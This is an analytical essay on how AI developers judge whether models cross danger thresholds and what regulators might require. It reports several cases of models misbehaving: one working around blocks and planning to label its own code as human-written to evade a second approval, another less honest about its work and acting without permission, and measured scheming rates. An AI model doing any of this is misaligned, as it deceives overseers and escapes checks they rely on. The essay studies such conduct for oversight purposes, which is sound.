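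In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company had not done so, although it claimed to have ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company decided in March 2025 not to keep a commitment of this kind. Anthropic had described the ability that would require ASL-4, so it could still test for it, but outsiders could not tell what the company would have had to do if the tests had gone badly.

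In May 2025, the month of the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, according to the same log. It argued that the danger came mainly from many users getting round the filters, and much less from a few employees stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but because Anthropic loosened the standard in the month it first had to meet it, the company will have trouble convincing outsiders that the argument came before the decision.

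### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. *AI and biological risk*, a forecast of when models will reach such thresholds, matches the High level in biology to the threshold Anthropic faced with Opus 4, which concerns help for novices. The Critical level concerns help for experts who want to develop new threats.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology. It said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as having High capability in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In both cases OpenAI applied the safeguards for the High level.

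Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company said a later version might reach that level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. An alert is easier to justify than a finding of danger because it is a weaker claim. It also commits the developer only to preparing safeguards, not to applying them.

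The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus among its members on a core biosafety threshold. This agreement is useful, but companies that agree on the threshold can still differ about how sure they must be that a model is below it.

### Could a model replace a researcher?

Anthropic also had trouble ruling out AI R&D-4, a threshold outside biology. A model would reach this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security, which it already had, and would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue aims of its own.

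On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It would have had to write a similar report if the model had crossed the threshold, so doing the work anyway avoided most of the harm that a wrong verdict could cause. This was sensible because writing a report takes little effort compared with the possible harm.

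Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the threshold. The new threshold covers AI systems with enough access and ability to make it *plausible* that they could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic believes several of its past models meet this description. Because the threshold requires only plausibility, the company can find that a model has crossed it without showing that the model could succeed at such sabotage.

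A separate threshold, for automated research, is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress in a way that is likely to lead to further acceleration. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing Claude Mythos 5, concluded that the model met neither condition. The automated tests were no longer much help, because the model's scores were too high to definitively rule out a dramatic acceleration.

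Anthropic relied mostly on its own experience of using the model. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, the company found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and nine in which it tried to work around a block instead of stopping. In one, the model planned to label its own code as a human's work so that the code would need one approval instead of two. These cases are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a senior engineer, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, since a careless assistant can still speed up a team.

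To judge whether progress had accelerated further, Anthropic looked at the trend in an index of capabilities. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (95% range 157.3 to 165.4), and its predecessor's best score was 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8). Both were above the earlier trend by a similar amount, so the company saw no sign of further acceleration. However, the ranges overlap so much that the index could easily miss it. Anthropic also cited internal measures of research speed that it did not publish. METR also tested the model and reached a conclusion consistent with the company's.

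In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. Under the new wording, a model does not cross it if the overall pace of AI progress stays constant, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools. For example, if progress would have slowed to 40% of its former pace without the tools but continues at 100% with them, the tools have made it two and a half times as fast, yet the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not show. That is a fair reason, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But this was the second revision in just over three months, and when a developer keeps refining a definition as its models approach it, someone else needs to check that the refinements are improvements.

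### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February rewrite: the "zone of ambiguity" just short of a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels alone. It cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that the highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

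Anthropic intended its capability thresholds to force staff to build safeguards before releasing a model, and it says this worked. It also planned to show governments and competitors the evidence when a model reached a threshold, and to ask them to act as well. Ambiguous results undermined this second plan because the tests never clearly showed when a model had reached a threshold.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also changes how the company handles doubt, which soon mattered for biology. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a danger threshold, it had to treat the threshold as crossed. Version 3.4 has no such general rule, and the company is expected to discuss in its regular risk reports whether it believes a threshold has been crossed.

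### The dispute over novel weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, is higher than CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing new weapons that could cause a catastrophe. This means a well-funded team could use the model for work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

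In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said that the model was near it and that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially raise the team's chances of success.

The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the dangerous capability threshold came from a peaceful exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

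This suggests that the model made up for missing expertise, but six teams is a very small sample. If expertise made no difference and the order were random, general biologists would take the top two places 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5). If specialists kept an advantage that made this result only 5% likely, the result would be four times as likely if the model had removed that advantage than if it hadn't. The exercise also can't show that the specialists would have won without the model, because all six teams had it.

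Other results supported the same conclusion. In a task that involved predicting and designing the properties of RNA sequences, Mythos 5 outscored at least 90% of 57 skilled human participants on prediction, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. Several experts who tried to misuse the model said it did work they would otherwise have hired a specialist to do.

Anthropic judged that the model fell short mainly because it rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new and because it had poor strategic judgement, carrying out plans even when it had noticed flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also observed that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best results from them takes scientific expertise.

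Anthropic's list of limitations included its own inability to test whether the model's biological designs would work. Under a rule-out standard, this gap in the evidence would be a reason to apply the safeguards, but Anthropic listed it with the reasons for finding that the model had not crossed the threshold.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* objects to CB-2 because of this kind of gap. A developer needs only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold. To conclude that it has, the developer needs evidence that the model is close to being able to support making a weapon from start to finish, and running that test would be unethical. Tests of knowledge or planning can therefore always look suggestive but insufficient, even if everyone involved is honest.

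The objection is right about the threshold, but some protections applied without proof that the model was dangerous. Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that pass advanced biology questions to an older, weaker model, and gave vetted users a version without them. One drawback was the range of biological questions that triggered the classifiers, which the commentator Zvi described in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* as "sometimes comically" broad. The trouble is that no rule required Anthropic to introduce these measures, and none would stop it from dropping them.

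The verdict affected security, because Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models that cross CB-2 at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels of protection against theft. It kept its existing ASL-3 controls for Mythos 5, but acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological abilities. It did not think states were prioritizing this. But nobody can take back a stolen copy, so waiting for clearer evidence is most dangerous in decisions about security.

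Under the 2025 rule, the same findings would probably have led to a different result. Anthropic would have had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which it could not do for a model near it. It would then have had to apply ASL-4 safeguards, which it had never fully defined and feared it could not achieve alone. Under the rule described earlier, a greater burden from restriction can justify asking for more evidence of danger. But that argument needs an estimate of the burden and the harm, and Anthropic did not give one.

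### How the wording of CB-2 changed

The threshold had changed two weeks before the verdict. Under the 2025 policy, the test was whether a model could substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme, for example by "substantially accelerating existing processes". By spring 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of an earlier model's tests, the threshold was whether a model could *significantly help* expert-backed teams produce weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the 26 May version of the policy, the threshold is whether a model can *substitute* for rare experts, and it covers weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

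The new wording is stricter about harm, because it includes less extreme disasters, but more lenient about ability, because a model can help an expert a great deal without replacing one. Anthropic said that an unprotected Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. That comes close to meeting the spring wording's condition about ability, so the verdict under that wording might have depended on whether the resulting weapon could be much worse than COVID-19.

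Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger more closely. This explanation has some merit, because "significantly help" is vague enough that a good textbook might qualify. It also seems easier to test whether a team with the model can match a specialist than whether the team has received significant help. But the company already had a more capable model on the way when it revised the threshold, and it could have reported its verdict under both wordings so that readers would know whether the change made a difference.

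Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about other models. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and judged that Opus 5.5, released in September, had not crossed CB-2. It said it held its judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but found the evidence thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given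 outsiders access to test for other risks. The reviewers' agreement makes Anthropic's conclusion more credible, but they saw only the public evidence.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a remedy similar to Google DeepMind's alerts, but with safeguards attached. Developers would commit in advance to measurable triggers, such as how much time a model saves or how often a human has to correct it. If a model met one, they would have to justify not adding safeguards. The rice exercise would easily have met a trigger of a tenfold saving in expert time, since the graders' average estimate was 72.5 days for work that took two. However, every new model, even a harmless one, could meet such triggers, and the proposal does not say where to set them.

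### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. This level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Reuters reported that the company also paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. The pause disrupted OpenAI's own work while the model's level was still in doubt, and it was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

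On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began a limited release two days later but, because of the designation, reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI took 25 days to move from doubt to a designation, while Anthropic has treated its models as possibly over the CB-1 threshold for more than a year. This may be partly because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but they cannot let it make a weapon. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability, where the warning signs were relatively clear. If so, waiting for a clear finding will tend to work better for cyberattacks than for biology, although a mistake about biology could be worse.

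### A standard or a label?

| Model and threshold | Developer's judgement | What followed | Error mainly guarded against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons help for novices (May 2025) | Not determined | ASL-3 safeguards | Under-caution |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology (July 2025) | No definitive evidence | Safeguards for High | Under-caution |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks (2025) | Alert reached, critical level not reached | Faster work on safeguards | Under-caution with later models |
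| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber (February 2026) | Could not rule it out | Safeguards for High | Under-caution |
| Claude Opus 4.6, entry-level researcher (February 2026) | Not crossed, but hard to rule out | Report on sabotage risk | Under-caution, at low cost |
| Claude Mythos 5, CB-2 (June 2026) | Not crossed, but near the border | Broader biology filters, same security | Under-caution in use, over-caution in security |
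| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber (August–September 2026) | Could not rule it out, then designated | Pause in some internal work, then restricted access | Under-caution |

All three companies took precautions before they had proof. But a standard should also constrain a developer when it would prefer to do something else. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this for Opus 4, because the company could keep the ordinary safeguards only by first making a case that it was unable to make. The same approach still applies to CB-1 in practice, since Anthropic says it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

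In the same document, the same company concluded that a model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but doubted that conclusion. It then chose which extra safeguards to add. Those safeguards may have been right, but "precaution" here describes the company's attitude, and an outsider could not have used it to predict what the company would do. As of early October 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced that any model has crossed CB-2 or its threshold for automated research.

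Anthropic admitted that precaution was also a poor way to persuade others. Suppose a company applies safeguards unless it is 95% sure that a model is below a threshold. When it applies them, others learn only that it sees more than a 5% chance that the model has reached the threshold. A government that would restrict a whole industry only if that chance were 50% would learn little from this, and a competitor that wants to avoid the expense of safeguards could say that the company found nothing.

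Jeffrey advised scientists to publish their probabilities, and Anthropic could have told other decision-makers more by publishing its own estimate of the chance that a model had dangerous capabilities. Its announcements instead used phrases such as "substantial uncertainty" and "much less clear", which could describe a chance of 10% or 45%. Any figure would have been rough and open to criticism, but the company had to form some view of the odds to make its decision. Because it described that view only vaguely, other decision-makers had to guess whether its doubts were large enough to concern them.

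## What must be shown before a dangerous technology goes ahead, and by whom?

No regulator tells AI developers how sure they must be that a model is safe, which is partly why they can be vague about how sure they are. In Britain, by contrast, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write a safety case and may not start work until a regulator is satisfied with it. But these industries can draw on decades of accidents and well-understood engineering, so AI regulators can borrow only some of their methods.

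### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A court explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be *grossly disproportionate* to the improvement.

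The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, applies this rule to risks in a middle range. It normally treats risks above that range as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and it rarely asks for further measures against risks below it.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten people, and a new valve would halve that chance. Over 20 years the valve would save 0.1 lives on average (0.0005 × 10 × 20). If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £200,000, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test if it cost £500,000. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must buy the valve, because it costs less than £600,000. British law sets no fixed multiple, and regulators expect a larger one where the risk is higher.

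The multiple also lowers the standard of evidence for adding a safeguard. Suppose the valve costs only £100,000, but the engineers aren't sure it will work. An ordinary analysis favours buying it if the chance of success is at least 50%, but with a multiple of three, a 17% chance is enough. The burden of proof also favours adding safeguards, because an employer on trial under the main British safety law has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

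Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for AI because an ordinary risk assessment breaks down if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, whose severity seems infinite, as in the ruin argument. Under ALARP, the developer keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. But if the loss were infinite, no cost could be grossly disproportionate, and the developer could never stop. ALARP helps only if people treat the catastrophe as enormously bad but finite. It also needs an upper limit on risk, since a model could have every practicable safeguard and still be too dangerous to release.

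Aviation's numerical limit, mentioned earlier, is one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Engineers can't test for a rate this low directly, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Manufacturers can supply these rates for pumps because they have watched thousands of pumps wear out. Nobody has comparable figures for the ways a language model might help an attacker.

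### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

A demanding standard does little good if the people applying it have already made up their minds. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case that should have identified the danger but did not.

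The senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and found, in the Nimrod Review (2009), that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. They saw their task as documenting that safety. The contractor left many hazards unresolved, and the firm acting as independent adviser approved the work without reading the contractor's reports.

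If the authors would have called the aircraft safe whether or not it was, their conclusion had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a fleet has flown 400,000 hours without a fire of this kind. By the rule of three, that excludes only fire rates above about one in 133,000 hours, 7,500 times the aviation limit.

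An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake. It may have announced a release date before anyone starts writing the safety case, and its earlier models will usually have caused no disaster. A reviewer can check for this by asking what the authors would have done if a result had gone the other way. If they had no plan to delay the release, the case was probably a formality.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Some AI researchers have since proposed that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. They are right about the history, but that doesn't show that a written opposing case would be useless, and one could have helped the Nimrod's reviewers.

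### Safety by design

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI researchers borrow the name "safety case" for arguments about finished systems. AI researchers often justify safety cases by citing their record in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports AI researchers' safety cases only if they also adopt those industries' methods.

They compare an AI model with an aircraft. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. Most AI safety cases rely much more heavily on the equivalent of a test flight. The Nimrod safety case supports their point, since it covered an aircraft that had first flown more than 30 years earlier.

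In the proposed alternative, developers first identify the hazards and remove the ones they can. They then reduce the others, and a named *risk owner* decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For the biology model, the developer would first ask whether it could remove dangerous material from the training data. The data are too vast to clean completely, so the developer would also train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards against those that still got through.

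The order of safety measures matters because the early ones protect against more threats. A thief who steals a model can run it without the filters, but can't so easily restore knowledge the model never acquired. A developer that starts its safety case after training has lost the chance to leave that knowledge out of the training data.

AI developers can't copy the whole method, though. An aircraft engineer can use established theory to predict how a thicker wing spar will behave. Nobody can predict nearly as well how a change in training data will affect a model, so developers still need tests to find out whether their design decisions worked. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods used for older systems may not work well for AI. As one example of risk reduction, they cite a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, according to OpenAI and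 Apollo Research, a testing organisation. Those rates were measured in tests, and some of the improvement could come from models recognising that they were being tested.

### What survives without failure data?

Of the safety rules used in other industries, numerical limits on risk are the hardest to apply to frontier AI. A regulator could require a yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 10 million, but no developer could show that it had met the limit. Strict enforcement would therefore ban every frontier model, while loose enforcement would encourage developers to invent figures.

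A regulator doesn't need failure data to put the burden of proof on the developer. It can also require a record of each hazard, what the developer did about it and who accepted the remaining risk. The record would make it much harder to overlook a hazard or to deny later that anyone had known about it, but it would not prove that the model is safe.

A developer can also still make a rough version of the comparison ALARP requires, between the cost of a safety measure and the risk it removes. The developer may not know whether a filter reduces the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1% or from 0.01% to 0.001%, but it may know that the filter is cheap and stops most attempts. That can be enough to show that leaving the filter out would be unreasonable.

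British operators often demonstrate ALARP by following their industry's established good practice. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI has no comparable set of standards. A regulator could begin with what the more careful companies already do. If one developer uses an effective safeguard at a reasonable cost, the others would have to adopt it or explain why they had not. The current version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a weak form of this idea. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises a "significant effort" to do so, but not necessarily a delay while it catches up.

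### How AI rules state their standard

Under Anthropic's policy, a developer should make a "strong argument" at each capability threshold. For known biological and chemical weapons, the developer should argue strongly that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that might sabotage their developer's work, the argument can be simple at first and rest on what the model cannot do, but it has to become more thorough as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

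OpenAI's main public standard is its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Under the framework, the company does not release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with Critical capability, the same condition also applies during development. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

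Governments have also mostly let companies set the standard. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, with a margin for uncertainty. They must then justify going ahead and say what would undermine that justification. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

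| Rule | What the developer must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | The chief executive and one other officer |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI's leadership, after internal advice |
| EU Code of Practice | Risks acceptable under the developer's own criteria | The developer, with oversight from the EU's AI Office |
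| Californian law | That it follows the framework it published | The developer, with state penalties for breaches |

None of these rules specifies how confident the developer must be. A chief executive might reasonably call an argument strong if it left her 80% sure that a model was safe, or she might insist on 99%. With the losses used earlier (1,000 for releasing a dangerous model and 100 for banning a safe one), a ban has the lower expected loss at 80% (80, against 200 for release), but release has the lower expected loss at 99% (10, against 99 for a ban).

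Anthropic does ask for more evidence in one case. Once AI can automate research, the company recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for claims that a model won't cause harm on its own initiative. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. This is a good reason for a higher standard, and it would also apply to a less capable model that helped write its own safety case.

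The "strong argument" is also a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It commits more firmly to publishing regular risk reports that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and wants outside bodies to judge which arguments are adequate. It also asks countries to harmonise their "standards of evidence" so that developers can't gravitate to the most lenient.

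OpenAI made a similar request in September 2026, writing in a post that common standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (covered in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Both companies are right that a shared definition would help, but neither has proposed one precise enough for two reviewers to apply the same way.

Another weakness of the Californian approach is that a company that must follow its own framework has a reason to promise little. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one document for the Californian law and kept its real policy separate. Anthropic says openly that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both Californian and European rules in one document. It applies to released models, but only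 in some cases to models in internal use, even though a model could escape its developer's control before it is released.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with a more substantive standard, which would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Lawmakers then agreed with the governor to bring the law closer to California's. "Unreasonable" is no more exact than "sufficiently minimized", but courts would decide what it meant, and they have long experience of judging what a reasonable company would have done.

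### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI has committed to working toward full safety cases for training, which it calls an "aspirational north star", without committing to a date. But by November 2026, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public use. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to.

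The company relies on different evidence at different stages. During training, it does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it depends on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. As a model gains access to more tools and people, the safety case has to depend more on evidence of how the model itself behaves.

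This is better than a single test before release. A developer can fix a fault found during training more cheaply than one found the week before launch, and has less money and publicity at stake if it stops. But OpenAI still decides what counts as "enough". Its internal safety group *may* review these decisions, but the published account doesn't say which ones it must review.

### A model that OpenAI held back

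In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model it had released less than a month earlier. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi, quotes the explanation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the *Wall Street Journal*. She said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

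The decision shows that a developer can reject a nearly finished product on safety grounds. It also suggests that a new model should behave no worse than the last one, a standard that doesn't require an estimate of absolute risk. Developers can test this fairly easily by giving both models the same tasks.

A comparative standard, which requires a new model to behave at least as well as the previous one, has three weaknesses. If the previous model was too dangerous, one that behaves equally well is also too dangerous. Small declines can accumulate. If testers can't detect a 5% increase in the rate of dishonest behaviour, ten successive models could each pass and leave the rate 63% higher. Finally, even a constant rate becomes more dangerous as models gain new abilities and access to more systems.

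OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since people don't want an assistant that lies about its work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The case is therefore little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that might help a few of them build a weapon.

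### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed rules for the whole industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

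They would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. For the first limit, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does. This is a promising choice because testers can check it by planting known misbehaviour in a model's work and counting how often the monitors catch it.

Perplexity is a less convincing trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier. He accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable in practice. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they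 come from the company's internal code.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific about enforcement in an essay published hours earlier. As Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), legislation should rest on five principles:

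- risk assessments, which would also cover the start of training and internal use;
- testing and audits by a government body or an approved outsider;
- independent evaluators inside each company, with access like that of an employee;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successor;
- safety and security requirements that become stricter as models become more capable.

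Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, under the second principle, authorities could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. The waiting period would be about 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself.

A waiting period requires no proof. It gives people time to study a model before the next one exists, which makes it easy to enforce and useful when nobody knows what to test for. But unless the regulator extends it, it ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has learned anything. The power to extend it therefore matters more than its length, and a regulator would need some standard for using that power.

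Under the fifth principle, authorities could block a model that had reached a capability level without meeting the matching requirements. Ambiguous test results would cause the same problem as they did for Anthropic's own thresholds. Developers could proceed under a rule-in standard for as long as the results remained ambiguous, while a rule-out standard would apply the requirements much earlier. A law could specify the standard in one sentence, and that choice might affect more models than the exact position of the threshold.

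Other critics think the plan is too weak however it is worded. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would avoid arguments about which safeguards are adequate, but regulators would still have to use much the same evidence to decide which systems were too powerful to control.

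### Can developers judge their own cases?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who judge the safety case also stand to lose revenue if it fails.

A developer's safety case can be weak evidence even when its staff are honest. Suppose they tend to resolve doubts in the developer's favour, and so would produce a convincing case for 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. A convincing case is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Given this likelihood ratio, a reader who began with a 30% estimate that the model was dangerous should lower it to 21%. If an outside reviewer would reject 80% of the convincing cases for dangerous models and 10% of those for safe ones, a case that passed the review would have a ratio of about 7 and would lower the reader's original estimate to about 6%.

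Developers can reply that they know their systems best. That is a good reason for them to write the safety case, as operators usually do in older industries, but it doesn't justify letting them decide whether the case succeeds. Their knowledge helps a reviewer only if they disclose it, and they disclose more when the person asking can refuse approval.

Companies can also create some internal opposition. Anthropic must show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report that it has broken its policy, and brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. These measures make it harder to hide a known problem, but they do less to correct a mistaken belief that most of the staff share, which was the trouble with the Nimrod.

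### What can outside reviewers see?

An outside reviewer can judge only what the company reveals. Anthropic sensibly requires reviewers to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and they should not depend on its approval for their living. They receive a nearly complete risk report, have 30 days to comment, and may publish their disagreements.

But the company has to arrange such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the report leaves out information outsiders would need. By early October 2026, Anthropic had not announced that any model had crossed that threshold. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. A reviewer who finds the argument weak can say so but can't stop a release.

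Evaluators working inside the company could see more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun. Zvi welcomes this but argues that the companies haven't given evaluators the same access as employees because they want to protect trade secrets and because full access is expensive and inconvenient. These are real drawbacks, and a leak of training methods could help competitors and spread dangerous abilities.

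Evaluators could work on the developer's premises, under the same confidentiality rules as its staff, and publish a list of what they asked for and did not receive. A regulator could then count each refusal against the developer, as civil courts may do when a party withholds evidence. The developer could still keep secrets, but it would have to decide which ones were worth weakening its safety case.

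Reviewers also need standards to judge a safety case against. According to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies have most of the relevant expertise, and industry engineers also help write standards for aircraft and cars. But if the same companies also decided whether they had met the standards, they would still be assessing themselves. Amodei's proposal for government-approved testers would separate writing the standards from checking whether companies meet them.

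Zvi doubts that audits alone will have much force, because a company could meet the risk report requirement with a document that reveals very little. He is probably right about any rule that specifies only a report's headings. A rule would be harder to evade if the auditor chose some of the tests and the company had to wait for the results.

### Would pausing only help careless rivals?

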